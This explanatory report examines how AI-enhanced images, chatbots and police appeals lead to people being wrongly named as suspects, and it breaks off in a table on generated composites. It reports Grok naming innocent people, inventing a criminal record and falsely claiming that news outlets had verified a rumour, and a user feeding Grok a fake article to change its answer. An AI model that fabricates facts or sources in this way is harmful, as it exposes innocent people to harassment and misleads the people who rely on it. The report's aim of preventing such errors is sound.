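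At least two men with that name suffered as a result. Steven Grove, who owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, resembled the man in the generated images. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE. Strangers attacked him on his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and denied his appeal. The other Steve Grove was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it believed it was facing a coordinated disinformation campaign.

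News organizations soon identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Officials had said that a car dragged the agent in an earlier incident, and a federal court filing about such an incident named Ross. Reporters could check this detail without seeing his face.

It is less clear how much the generated face contributed to the false name. Cooper and Farid write that the image fueled the misidentification. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reported that people appeared to be running the fake faces through face recognition and getting false matches, but also suggested the name may have come from the newspaper's publisher. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) could not establish where the name came from. If a face search produced it, the software had matched the gun-shop owner to an invented face. If the name came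 first, his chance resemblance to the picture made a baseless rumor seem verified.

In the Idaho case, police themselves identified Chad Williams, 24, as the gunman in a deadly shooting at an In-N-Out Burger on August 1, 2026, so the case did not involve a wrong name. That day an X account posted an "enhanced" picture of a man holding a weapon. It drew more than 1.4 million views, and the *New York Post* published it as a picture of Williams.

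Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found a blurrier picture on Facebook and Reddit that appeared to be the source of the viral image, with the same red wall, car tire and bush. In the sharp version, the wall rippled and the man's forearms joined the weapon in an anatomically odd way. ABC News later published a college photograph of Williams, which a law enforcement source had confirmed, and his features did not match those in the viral image. A local police spokesman could not immediately say whether the viral image was authentic. The name was right, but readers of a large newspaper saw a face that was probably not his, and people would have been looking for the wrong face if the gunman had still been at large.

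AI tools also invent objects. After the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minnesota in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of a confiscated gun. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) reports that people enhanced blurry video to try to find the gun, and the tools produced a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the photograph.

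### When enhancement helps recognition

Some researchers design restoration methods to preserve a person's identity, and test whether recognition software can still match the restored image to the right person. Their work is the strongest argument that generative enhancement does not always mislead.

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain from single pictures in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, a project of the University of Bradford and Dubai Police. They damaged photographs of 3,000 people with blur, noise, heavy compression and other faults. Repairing them with a diffusion model raised overall recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%.

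This result calls for caution because the damage was artificial, and the researchers warn that real forensic images usually have several faults at once. The rates they give for each type of damage are all multiples of 1/21, such as 4.8%, 9.5% and 52.4%, as one would expect if they used only 21 pictures per type, although the paper reports 24,000 recognition attempts. The paper also gives no false match rate, so a reader cannot tell how often a repaired face would match a stranger.

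In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) got a less favorable result on a harder task. Recognition software had to match a picture of a person to another picture of the same person in a lineup of six, where the other five faces were chosen for their similarity to that person. The researchers then used AI to turn the six faces to the front and sharpen them. Accuracy fell when they did this to every lineup, but rose when they did it only to the lineups that a separate program had predicted the software would get wrong. Restoration therefore made some pictures easier to match and others harder. Someone enhancing a single still on a phone has no such program to predict whether it will help.

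Restoration works better when a model has more real pictures of the person. Dos Santos and colleagues shrank faces to 16 by 16 pixels, the size in the worked example, and gave their model other low-quality pictures of the same person, as a video might provide. They compared it with GFPGAN, which restores a face from one picture, by counting how often the right person came first in a face search. The test used 500 people from a celebrity collection and 90 from a surveillance collection.

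| Test | Method | Right person first, without enhancement | Right person first, with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Farid, six-picture lineups | Every lineup restored | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| Norman and Farid, six-picture lineups | Only predicted failures restored | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| dos Santos and colleagues, 500 celebrities | GFPGAN, one picture | 11.8% | 19.8% |
| dos Santos and colleagues, 500 celebrities | New model, several pictures | 11.8% | 59.6% |
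| dos Santos and colleagues, 90 people under surveillance | GFPGAN, one picture | 31.1% | 17.8% |
| dos Santos and colleagues, 90 people under surveillance | New model, several pictures | 31.1% | 52.2% |

The one-picture program made recognition on the surveillance pictures worse than leaving the small faces alone. The new model made it much better, but still put a wrong person first in nearly half of the searches, even though the gallery held only 90 people, far fewer than a police gallery. The researchers also knew that all the extra pictures showed the same person, whereas a detective working from several cameras has to establish that first. More frames also will not reveal the mouth of a person who wears a mask in all of them.

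*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) gives a few examples of faces from real security cameras that software matched to the wrong person before enhancement and to the right one afterward. Enhancement can therefore correct an error in real footage, but these examples don't show how often it would turn a correct match into a wrong one.

Other methods get the missing detail from good photographs of the person. *AlbumVSR* (2026) sharpens video of a face using a personal photo album, and describes an earlier method that needs one to four reference photographs. *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar methods for filling in hidden parts of a face. *MeInTime* (2026) extends the approach to reference photographs taken when the person was a different age, and warns that without any references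 a restored face may drift from the person's true identity, especially when the damage is severe.

In *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on a few photographs of one person, then used it to enlarge tiny pictures of that person 16 times in each direction. Using more than about five photographs brought little further benefit. Face recognition software accepted 89.6% of the results as the right person, compared with 50.3% for CodeFormer, a widely used program that does not use reference photographs.

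Tuning the model on photographs of a person is useful for restoring old family videos, but it cannot identify a stranger, because the user has to know who the person is before choosing the photographs. It could also produce false evidence. When Yang and colleagues tuned the model on person A and then gave it a blurred picture of person B, the output took on A's facial features. A detective who sharpened a still using the suspect's photographs would therefore get a picture that looked like the suspect, even if the still showed someone else.

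Generative editing is defensible for identification when most of the face is real and visible. *FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by an employee of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a method for editing portraits of people who have died violently so that authorities can release them to the public. The method confines changes to the injured parts and is designed to preserve identifying features. Someone who knew the dead person can look at a face that is mostly as the camera recorded it. When AI is used to unmask a suspect, it replaces half the face, and the people who see the image are usually strangers to the suspect.

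### Tests for a picture that is already circulating

The original is the most useful thing to find. A moderator or reporter can search for earlier and blurrier copies, as Tuquero did in the Idaho case, and compare the picture with what the police released. If nobody can produce the frame it came from, the picture has no value for identifying anyone. They also need to establish where the original came from, because a blurry picture can be fake or show someone else.

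Once an examiner has the original image, they should check how much of the face it shows. Any part that a mask, sunglasses or a hand covers in the original is made up in the enhanced version, however natural it looks. If the face is only 16 or 20 pixels wide, most of the fine detail is made up too. Anyone comparing the face with a named person should use the original frame and accept that it may be too poor to support an answer.

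It also helps to check parts of the image outside the face where the true appearance is known. A flag has a fixed design, a wall is normally straight, and a watch should not appear on a wrist that was bare in the original. In the Kirk pictures, even people who did not know what the man looked like could tell from the shirt that the image had been altered. Such an error shows that a model has redrawn at least part of the picture. The absence of errors does not show that the face is right, since a better model, or one that edits only the face, may not make them.

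When several AI versions of the same face differ on a feature, such as whether the chin is narrow or broad, the original image does not settle that feature. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence, because a model can repeatedly produce the same typical chin. An investigator can test a tool on a masked picture of a colleague and compare the results with the colleague's real face, but should keep the results off social media.

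Neither people nor chatbots can reliably spot a generated face by looking. UNSW reports that people overrate their ability, and that even super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good with real faces, had only a modest advantage. When Gizmodo asked Google's Gemini about one of the fake images of the ICE agent, it replied that the image was probably a real photograph. Gemini can also check for SynthID, an invisible watermark, but only Google's tools add it to pictures, so a negative result does not rule out a picture from Grok or ChatGPT. Other detection programs can point to suspicious areas, which a person should then compare with the original.

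If the picture turns out to be AI-generated, investigators should disregard both its likeness to a named person and any lack of likeness. A tip-line officer can still ask whether the sender had another reason for naming that person. If the sender got the name by putting the generated face into a face-search website, the officer should disregard the search result too. The officer should keep the image with the tip and mark it as AI-generated, so that a colleague who opens the file later does not mistake it for a clearer frame from the same camera.

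## Judging an AI assistant's answer about who someone is

Some of the names that reach a tip line or a newsroom come from an AI assistant. A person asks a chatbot who is in a picture, or asks Grok under a post on X whether a rumor is true, and gets a fluent answer that includes a full name. How reliable that name is depends on how the assistant arrived at it, which the reader usually cannot see.

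### How an assistant arrives at a name

AI assistants write their answers with a language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that the output is "not based on fact checking". A name can get into an answer in four main ways.

The model may produce its answer from patterns it learned in training. Training ends before a new crime happens, so the model cannot have learned who committed it, but it can still give a plausible answer. Fortune's *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI* (2025) reports one man's complaint that ChatGPT had generated a false statement that he killed his children. A model can also add invented details to a correct name. After a shooting in Idaho killed two firefighters in June 2025, Grok generated an account of the suspect,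 Wess Roley, that included a 2024 arrest for assault. PolitiFact's *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* reports that a national check found no adult criminal record for him.

Many assistants now search the web or social media before they answer. The software adds text from related pages or posts to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the answer. If most posts in the first hour after an incident repeat one wrong name, that name becomes a likely answer. The answer can also leave out details that would help a reader judge the claim, such as that it came from an anonymous account or said only that someone "looks like" the suspect.

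When the question includes a photograph, the assistant may take the name from the surrounding text, but that name can belong to the photographer, a witness or the victim. In 2025 a Sydney newspaper published an illustration about a historical child murder case and credited the illustrator, as newspapers usually do. UTS (2026) describes how Google's AI summaries then picked up the illustrator's name along with the murdered child's.

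The assistant may also work from the face. A model that accepts images can learn to associate a celebrity's face with a name from many captioned photographs, but it has probably seen few or none of a private person. Some assistants can also pass the picture to an image-search tool and take a name from a page that shows a similar picture. Either method can name a look-alike, as a face search can, but the user gets a sentence instead of a list of candidates with scores. Companies have different rules on whether their assistants may identify people from faces.

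Assistants used to decline such questions more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In 2024, most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics because of their training. A year later, with web search added, they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts. This improved some answers, but it also meant that users who asked too early got a name when "nobody knows yet" would have been correct.

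### Grok and Google after the Kirk shooting

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect in the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk before the authorities released Tyler Robinson's name. CBS News did not count the correct or cautious answers Grok gave in the same hours, so the ten posts cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The best-documented case of a wrong name is Michael Mallinson's. A rumor said he was a Utah Democrat and the suspect in the Kirk assassination, and users asked Grok whether it was true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes the reply, which called him the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, told *The New York Times* that he lived in Toronto and had been there during the shooting.

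Grok's reply also described two photographs, one that appeared to show Mallinson at the scene and the other his profile picture. Someone had probably put the two faces side by side to suggest a resemblance. The reply turned that suggestion into a claim about where Mallinson had been.

Google made a different mistake about Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shot. Google's AI Overview, a summary that sometimes appears above search results, called him the FBI's person of interest when his name was searched late on Thursday, September 11. By Friday morning the same search no longer gave that answer. A Google spokesperson told CBS News that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. Many articles about the shooting probably mentioned both Kozak and a person of interest, and the summary may have confused the two.

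By the time Grok generated a reply stating that it had identified the wrong person, the wrong face and name were circulating on X. Such a reply is also weaker than a newspaper's correction. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* argues that a chatbot cannot admit a mistake or apologize, because it generates an apology the same way it generates any other text. An apology in one thread does not withdraw the earlier posts or ensure that the next user gets a different answer.

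Sundar told CBS News that people tend to see AI as less biased or more reliable than an unknown person online. If he is right, people are more likely to believe a rumor when an assistant repeats it, even though the evidence for it is the same.

### A false name at Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner, wrestled a gun from one of them. The false name that followed was for al Ahmed, not a suspect, but the posts show unusually clearly how a name gets into an assistant's answer.

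*Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) found that a website created on the day of the attack had published an article calling the hero Edward Crabtree. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported how the name reached Grok's answers. When one user told Grok to state the "real name of the hero at Bondi Beach", it correctly answered Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the false article. Grok's next answer named Crabtree and added that he had been shot twice and that the prime minister had visited him.

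Grok had more text in its input for the second answer than for the first, but no better evidence. Startup Daily reported that other X users then prompted Grok for the Crabtree answer to contradict posts praising Ahmed. It thought that AI had probably written the false article too. Each new post repeating Crabtree's name gave assistants another page to retrieve.

Grok made its first error early Monday morning. Its answers gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it, but it still sometimes named Crabtree, once in reply to a question about a children's book. A person could have quickly seen that the source was unreliable, because the site had only one other readable article, a fake story about a climate summit, and most of its links didn't work.

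AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that Grok also wrongly described the footage of Ahmed as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. X users added a note calling this misleading and confirming that the video was real. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) adds that Grok falsely claimed one of the victims had staged his injuries.

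### Errors that came to light in 2026

In June 2026, people in Britain were trying to name the officers in police footage from Southampton. The footage showed them handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student who was dying of stab wounds, after his killer had lied to the police. Social media users shared an old photograph of Christi Hill and a colleague, and Grok then named both as the arresting officers. Q Radio quotes the opening of Grok's post, which attributed the names to "public reports and identifications".

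Hill had left the force in April 2024, 20 months before the stabbing. She said in Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’* that a few derogatory comments grew within four or five hours into an onslaught from thousands of people. Police moved her to a safe location. The post seems to have disappeared, and Grok later generated an acknowledgment of the error.

Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* reports that the Hampshire Police Federation, the officers' staff association, confirmed that neither person had been involved. The fact-checker also found that the photograph appeared to come from old articles about a police bravery award. The picture therefore did show Hill, so even a perfect face match would have produced the same false accusation.

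Google's AI summary combined details about Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, with another man's criminal record because the two share a surname. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) reports that a First Nation canceled his December 2025 concert after its organizers read online that he had been convicted of sexual offenses. Google amended the result, and MacIsaac later sued, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

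### How often assistants get the news wrong

Tests of assistants on news give very different error rates, mostly because they use different kinds of questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on facts that BBC News had reported the same day. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already spreading. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers to questions about current affairs. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that included questions about elections.

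| Test | Assistants | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | 2,100 questions, 12,600 answers | Best systems over 90% right on multiple choice; accuracy 11–13% lower in free responses |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 | 10 false claims | Chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time |
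| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Law, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | More than 3,100 questions on all topics | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | News questions in 14 languages | 45% of answers had a significant issue; 31% had a significant sourcing issue |

The 90% figure is for questions whose answers a major news organization had already published. In the hours before police name a culprit, no such answer exists and a false one may be circulating widely, which is closer to NewsGuard's test than to the BBC questions. People also type open questions instead of choosing from a list, so the lower free-response figure is more relevant.

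The wording of the question also matters. According to Stanford HAI's account of the study by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply whenever a question's premise was slightly off. "Why did he do it?" has a false premise if it is asked about the wrong man. "Have police named a suspect, and where did they say so?" is safer because the answer can be no.

In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about the origin of pictures and videos. It did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also said the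 trial had not tested the usual consumer version of ChatGPT.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported a more favorable result. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries in search engines called for more caution. Newer models may be better, but the stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had had up to eight months to publish rebuttals that an assistant could find. No such rebuttals exist yet for someone a crowd has just named.

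These tests did not measure how often an assistant correctly names a stranger from their face. A useful test would include many people whose photographs are not online and count how often the assistant names somebody anyway.

### What browsing agents change

A browsing agent is an AI assistant that searches, opens pages and follows links with little supervision. It can do in minutes what once took a volunteer an evening, and can repeat the work for every name on a list. Much of what it finds will be weak evidence, such as an old argument, a similar jacket in a holiday photograph or a week without posts.

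Many weak clues can look damning together even when the person is innocent. Suppose an agent checks 200 details about an innocent man, and each has a 2% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence. It will find about four suspicious ones (200 × 0.02). An accuser can post those four and leave out the other 196. Anyone who receives a dossier like this should ask how many details the agent checked and how many people it investigated.

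The agent may also cite copies of one post as separate sources, unless the user has it trace each claim to its first appearance. A report about an innocent person may contain a home address or the names of relatives. Once someone posts the report, strangers can use those details, even if the agent's conclusion was cautious.

A careful investigator can just as easily have the assistant look for facts that would rule the person out. A race result or a recorded public meeting might place someone in another city at the time of the crime. Finding nothing means little, because most people's alibis are in work schedules, phone records and other people's memories, which the assistant can't search.

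### Police summaries of tips and evidence

Police have a strong reason to use assistants for reading, because an assistant can group thousands of tips by subject or translate them. But it can also add something that was never in the file. West Midlands Police in England used fictional content from Microsoft Copilot when banning football fans, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later retired, according to a news item listed in Feedbagel's *Former police officer forced into hiding*. That incident did not involve identifying a suspect, but an invented sentence in a case summary could also send detectives to the wrong address.

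A summary may also merge two people who share a surname, as Google's did with MacIsaac, or describe a witness as a person of interest, as happened to Kozak. Each line should therefore link to the original message, and an officer should read that message before acting on the summary. The officer should also keep the summary so that a prosecutor or defense lawyer can later see what influenced the inquiry.

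Omissions are harder to notice. A summary that ranked tips by how often a name came up would have put the Reddit post about the Brown gunman's car near the bottom, because it named nobody. Officers can guard against this by reading a random sample of the low-ranked tips and having the assistant list separately any tips from people who report seeing something in person.

### Where an assistant can help

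Assistants are more useful for checking a name than for supplying one. When Information Age later asked Grok who had tackled the Bondi gunman, Grok correctly named Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to the newly registered website. A moderator could open that site and check the explanation within minutes. Someone could have traced Hill's photograph to its first appearance in a similar way, and the award articles would have shown that it was unrelated to the arrest.

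AI assistants debunk false claims best after a person has done the original checking. Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, and in some cases every model that had been wrong was now right, often because it had found the fact check. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok corrected one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then produced another, that he was not the mayor.

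Police and newsrooms can help AI assistants answer accurately by publishing a clear correction early, on a page that search tools can read. If detectives rule someone out but don't announce it, the rumor is the only text an assistant can retrieve.

### What an answer must show before anyone acts on it

An answer should lead to a primary source, meaning the police statement, court filing or firsthand account where the claim began. The person checking has to open that source, since Grok's answer about Mallinson named three news organizations and this proved nothing. An answer that cites only "public reports", as Grok's did for Hill, fails this test. Even a real link may not support the sentence beside it. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* cites a May 2026 study of 98,020 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, which found 11% unsupported.

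The checker should also note when the source was published, when the event it describes took place and when the assistant gave its answer. A man whom police detained at noon may be free by evening, and an assistant may combine reports from both times. For an unfamiliar website, the registration date can also be revealing, as it was for the site that invented Crabtree.

Finally, someone who did not rely on the same source has to confirm the name. A second chatbot doesn't count, because it may have found the same pages or make the same mistake. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labeled the same fake picture of an airplane window as real in Full Fact's trial. A call to the police press office or the person's employer can confirm the name, as long as the caller asks an open question and does not spread the accusation. Until then, a tip-line officer can log the name as unconfirmed, along with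 the exact question the sender typed, since a leading question may explain the chatbot's answer.

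## Issuing and correcting a public appeal

A public appeal can reach the one person who knows something, as it did in Providence when John walked up to officers. It can also start a wrongful identification by itself. People have good reason to trust a picture from a police account more than one from a stranger, and newsrooms that repeat the caption often cannot check it.

### The picture from the Brooklyn parade

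On September 2, 2024, someone opened fire at the West Indian American Day parade in Brooklyn, killing Denzel Chan, 25, and wounding four other people. Seventeen days later, the New York Police Department (NYPD) posted a surveillance picture of a boy in a hoodie and shorts on X and Instagram. The department wrote in the caption that he had "discharged a firearm" at the parade.

The boy was Camden Lee, 15. *A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn* (Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Lee had arrived from football practice with a teammate minutes before the shooting, and that a bullet grazed the teammate's shoulder. Lee said the camera had caught his shock after he watched his friend leave on a stretcher.

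The picture was sharp and did show Lee near the parade. The error was in the caption, so a better image would not have prevented it, but rechecking the department's own statements might have. Just after the shooting, the chief of patrol had described a slim man in his 20s wearing a paint-stained brown shirt and a bandana, and Lee wore neither. That description could have been wrong too, but the mismatch gave police a reason to ask what evidence tied the boy to the gun. The NYPD has not explained why it picked him out.

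Lee's mother immediately called a lawyer, who offered to bring Lee to homicide detectives that night. Police set the meeting for the following week. According to Lee, his mother and the lawyer, the detectives then said that Lee was not a suspect. The department deleted its posts but did not announce that they were false.

By then the NYPD had sent the picture to newspapers and television stations, which kept using it. A senior official later texted some outlets off the record, asking them to leave it out of follow-up stories, so they could not tell their audiences why they had dropped it. An Instagram page with 750,000 followers still showed Lee's face, and commenters tagged Chan's friends and relatives beneath it. Strangers found Lee's accounts and sent death threats. His mother, fearing gang retaliation, moved the family out of the city for a time, and he missed weeks of school.

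In December, as attention was fading, police raised the reward in the case to $10,000. They did not send out Lee's picture again, but many outlets used the old one in their coverage. "It brought it all back to the start," Lee said.

The NYPD apologized in February 2025, nearly five months after the post and only after the Associated Press had reported on its silence. The department admitted that it "should have immediately corrected this misstatement", according to Newsday. The same statement called Lee a "person of interest" because he had been at the scene before, during and after the shooting. That was also true of many other people at the parade, and readers who take the phrase to mean suspect would still have doubted him. Detectives had reportedly wanted to ask Lee what he saw, so "possible witness" would have been accurate.

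A city watchdog had just examined how the NYPD ran its social media because of insulting posts from senior officers, not because of Lee's case. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2025) found that the department's written policy had no approval process for posts and no guidance on their content. The NYPD (2025) accepted all six of the watchdog's recommendations that April. They cover approval, training and appropriate content, but none mentions publishing a correction. Offenhartz reports that the watchdog also urged the department to write down its rules on deleting posts. Such a rule would not have helped Lee much unless it also required the department to explain the deletion.

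### Choosing the picture, the words and the tip line

Before releasing a picture, police should be able to say what connects the person in it to the crime. Footage of someone firing a gun justifies a much stronger caption than footage of someone standing nearby. Police should also consider whether they can find the person without a public appeal, by showing the still to shop staff or local officers. Even if the caption is right, a witness who sees the published picture may later remember it instead of the culprit. Detectives should therefore take witnesses' descriptions before publishing, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

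Several uncropped frames are usually better than one close-up because they show clothing, build and surroundings as well as the face. In the Brown manhunt, police had to rely mostly on those other details because the gunman wore a mask. On the Monday after the shooting, they released three videos of a masked man in a two-tone jacket, and the FBI described him as about 5 feet 8 inches tall and stocky, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. They also published a map of the streets where cameras had recorded him, hoping residents would check their own cameras, according to My Hometown Today's *Tips solicited for Brown University still at-large shooter* (2025).

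The appeal that brought John forward shows how much the wording matters. Like Lee, he was an unidentified person on camera who had been close to a gunman. In a post quoted by Boston 25 News (2025), the Providence police asked for help "identifying and speaking to" a man who had been "in proximity of the person of interest". That wording didn't accuse him, but some readers probably suspected him anyway. The police could have reduced the risk by adding that he might be a witness.

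Routine appeals can be just as restrained. *Detectives Seek Public's Assistance Identifying Subject in a Robbery*, from the Fayetteville Police Department in North Carolina, gives a named detective's phone number and an anonymous tip line, and ends with a reminder that all suspects are innocent until proven guilty. The reminder is well meant, but it implies that the person in the picture is a suspect, which the word "subject" in the title does not.

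An appeal should send everyone to one official number or form, so that people have an alternative to naming someone in the replies. The form should ask people how they know what they are reporting, and accept original photo and video files. A reward can persuade a reluctant acquaintance to call, but it may also attract guesses. The FBI tied its $50,000 reward in the Brown case to identification, arrest and conviction, so a guess alone would earn nothing.

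### Official statements in the Brown manhunt

President Donald Trump made the first official error while students were still sheltering. He posted that the suspect was in custody, then retracted this about 20 minutes later, attributing the reversal to the university's police. *Trump's posts on Brown shooting, Reiner killing highlight a rush to post* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025) quotes a student who had told people not to believe the first post and to stay inside. Anyone who believed that post might have gone outside while the gunman was still free.

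FBI Director Kash Patel had made a similar announcement on the day of Charlie Kirk's killing and withdrew it in less than two hours. He later said he had no regrets because he was being transparent about the FBI's work. Juliette Kayyem, a former Homeland Security official, replied in effect that hearing from the FBI director between the start of an investigation and an indictment does not make the public safer. Her rule seems too strict for a manhunt, when people need to know whether to stay indoors. But an official can say that officers are questioning someone and that the search continues, which discloses the detention without implying that the danger is over.

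On Sunday, December 14, police in the Brown case detained a military veteran whom they called a person of interest. They released him after determining that the evidence pointed elsewhere. By then some news outlets had published his name, often citing unnamed law enforcement sources. McCarthy describes the many posts that followed, some with the veteran's picture and others with pictures of a different man who shared his name. Police had never detained this second man, so clearing the veteran could do little to help him.

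Rhode Island Attorney General Peter Neronha said of the leaked name, "It's hard to put that back in the bottle." Officials therefore need a rule, set in advance, that nobody confirms a detained person's name, on or off the record, before charges. The rule also protects the case, because a defense lawyer can later point jurors to the first person officials seemed to accuse. Sherman and Jacobson recall Richard Jewell, an innocent man who became an early suspect in the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing. The US attorney general eventually apologized to him, and several news organizations paid him settlements.

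Neronha also responded to the online accusations against Kharbouch by saying that police would be looking for the student if the name meant anything to the investigation. This was firmer than a refusal to comment, which people who believed the accusations could have read as confirmation, but the claims continued.

On Wednesday, December 17, Providence police chief Oscar Perez urged the public not to rely on AI-generated images and to get updates from the department, according to NewsNation's *Police seek individual seen near man wanted in Brown shooting*. Officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of their pictures could lead to more misidentifications. CBS News reported that police had posted all their released images on one page of their website, where anyone could compare a circulating picture with the official ones.

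The warning would have been clearer if police had not used the word "enhanced" themselves. A day earlier they had posted an "enhanced video", as CBS News' *Brown University shooting investigators release new "enhanced" footage of person of interest* (2025) shows. The clips were zoomed in, and calling them that would have been clearer. An agency that brightens or enlarges a picture should name the change and publish the original beside it.

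### When police generate the face

Some police departments have themselves published AI-made images. Police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, released their first in April 2025, according to KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025). It showed a man with a mustache who was wanted over an attempted kidnapping. The second, released in early December, concerned a man who had fired a gun the month before.

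The department's artist, Officer Mike Bonasera, interviews the witness and draws a composite sketch from the witness's description. ChatGPT then turns the sketch into something like a photograph. With the witness present, Bonasera asks it for changes such as an older face or a wider chin. Clark quotes him in *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* as saying that this goes on until the witness says "that's the guy".

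Bonasera defends the method by saying that people ignore pencil drawings. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025) reports that the first image brought what he called a "deluge of tips". Attention does help, since someone who knows the culprit has to notice an appeal before answering it. But it also draws tips from people who know a look-alike. If a picture reached a million people and one in 5,000 knew somebody who resembled it, police could receive 200 tips, nearly all of them about innocent people. In Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*, Bonasera describes the response as overwhelming for detectives.

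Neither image had led to an arrest by December 2025, according to Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*, and news outlets do not appear to have reported one since. These two open cases cannot show whether the method works, because many ordinary sketches do not lead to arrests either.

The main objection is that a photo-like face suggests the witness was more certain than they were. "One good thing about a sketch is it's sketchy," Brandon Garrett, a Duke University law professor, told Phoenix New Times. A sketch can leave the shape of a nostril vague, but a realistic image has to show a specific shape. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worried more about an image with six subtle differences than about one that is far off, which people would notice. Bonasera accepts that the public may think police know more than they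 do, but says that witnesses approve every image and that police use them only to generate leads. Approval offers limited protection, because a witness who has watched a face change on a screen may no longer be able to tell it apart from the one they remember.

Both Goodyear images carried a notice saying they were AI-generated and did not depict a real person. Yet the appeal asked viewers to recognize a real person in them, and anyone could crop the notice out. The first image also closely resembled an AI-made action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted a day earlier.

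Jail staff in League City, Texas, took a blurry booking photograph of a woman charged with organized retail theft, and an officer altered it with the design program Canva. Police put the result in press releases and on Facebook. *League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026) reports that the department had no rules on AI and promised a review, starting with retraining jail staff to take clear pictures. The woman was already in custody, so retaking the photograph would have solved the problem. Booking photographs are also used in face-search galleries and photo lineups, so an altered copy should never go into the police database.

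In September 2026, an Auckland police employee used AI on a photograph of a recovered bass guitar because it looked too blurry. *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (News Wire, 2026) reports that the tool put the logo of Squier, a budget brand, on a Fender worth NZ$4,299. Commenters who knew guitars noticed that the logo didn't match the price in the post, but few people could have caught a similar change to a stranger's jaw. The edit broke the force's AI policy. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that a sheriff in North Carolina took down an AI-altered picture from a burglary appeal the same month and ended the practice.

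### How close a generated composite can get

Bonasera tested his method on old sketches of people police had since arrested, and the results impressed his chief and the county attorney. This kind of test can easily make the method look more accurate than it is. Cases that end in an arrest may have had better sketches than most, and anyone who knows what the arrested person looks like will see a likeness more easily.

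Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IdentiFace*, measured accuracy more strictly. Their system generates a face from a written description, a rough sketch and a tiny picture of 8 by 8 pixels, such as a poor camera might supply. They then ran a face search with each generated face. These are the results for celebrity photographs:

| What the generator received | Right person ranked first |
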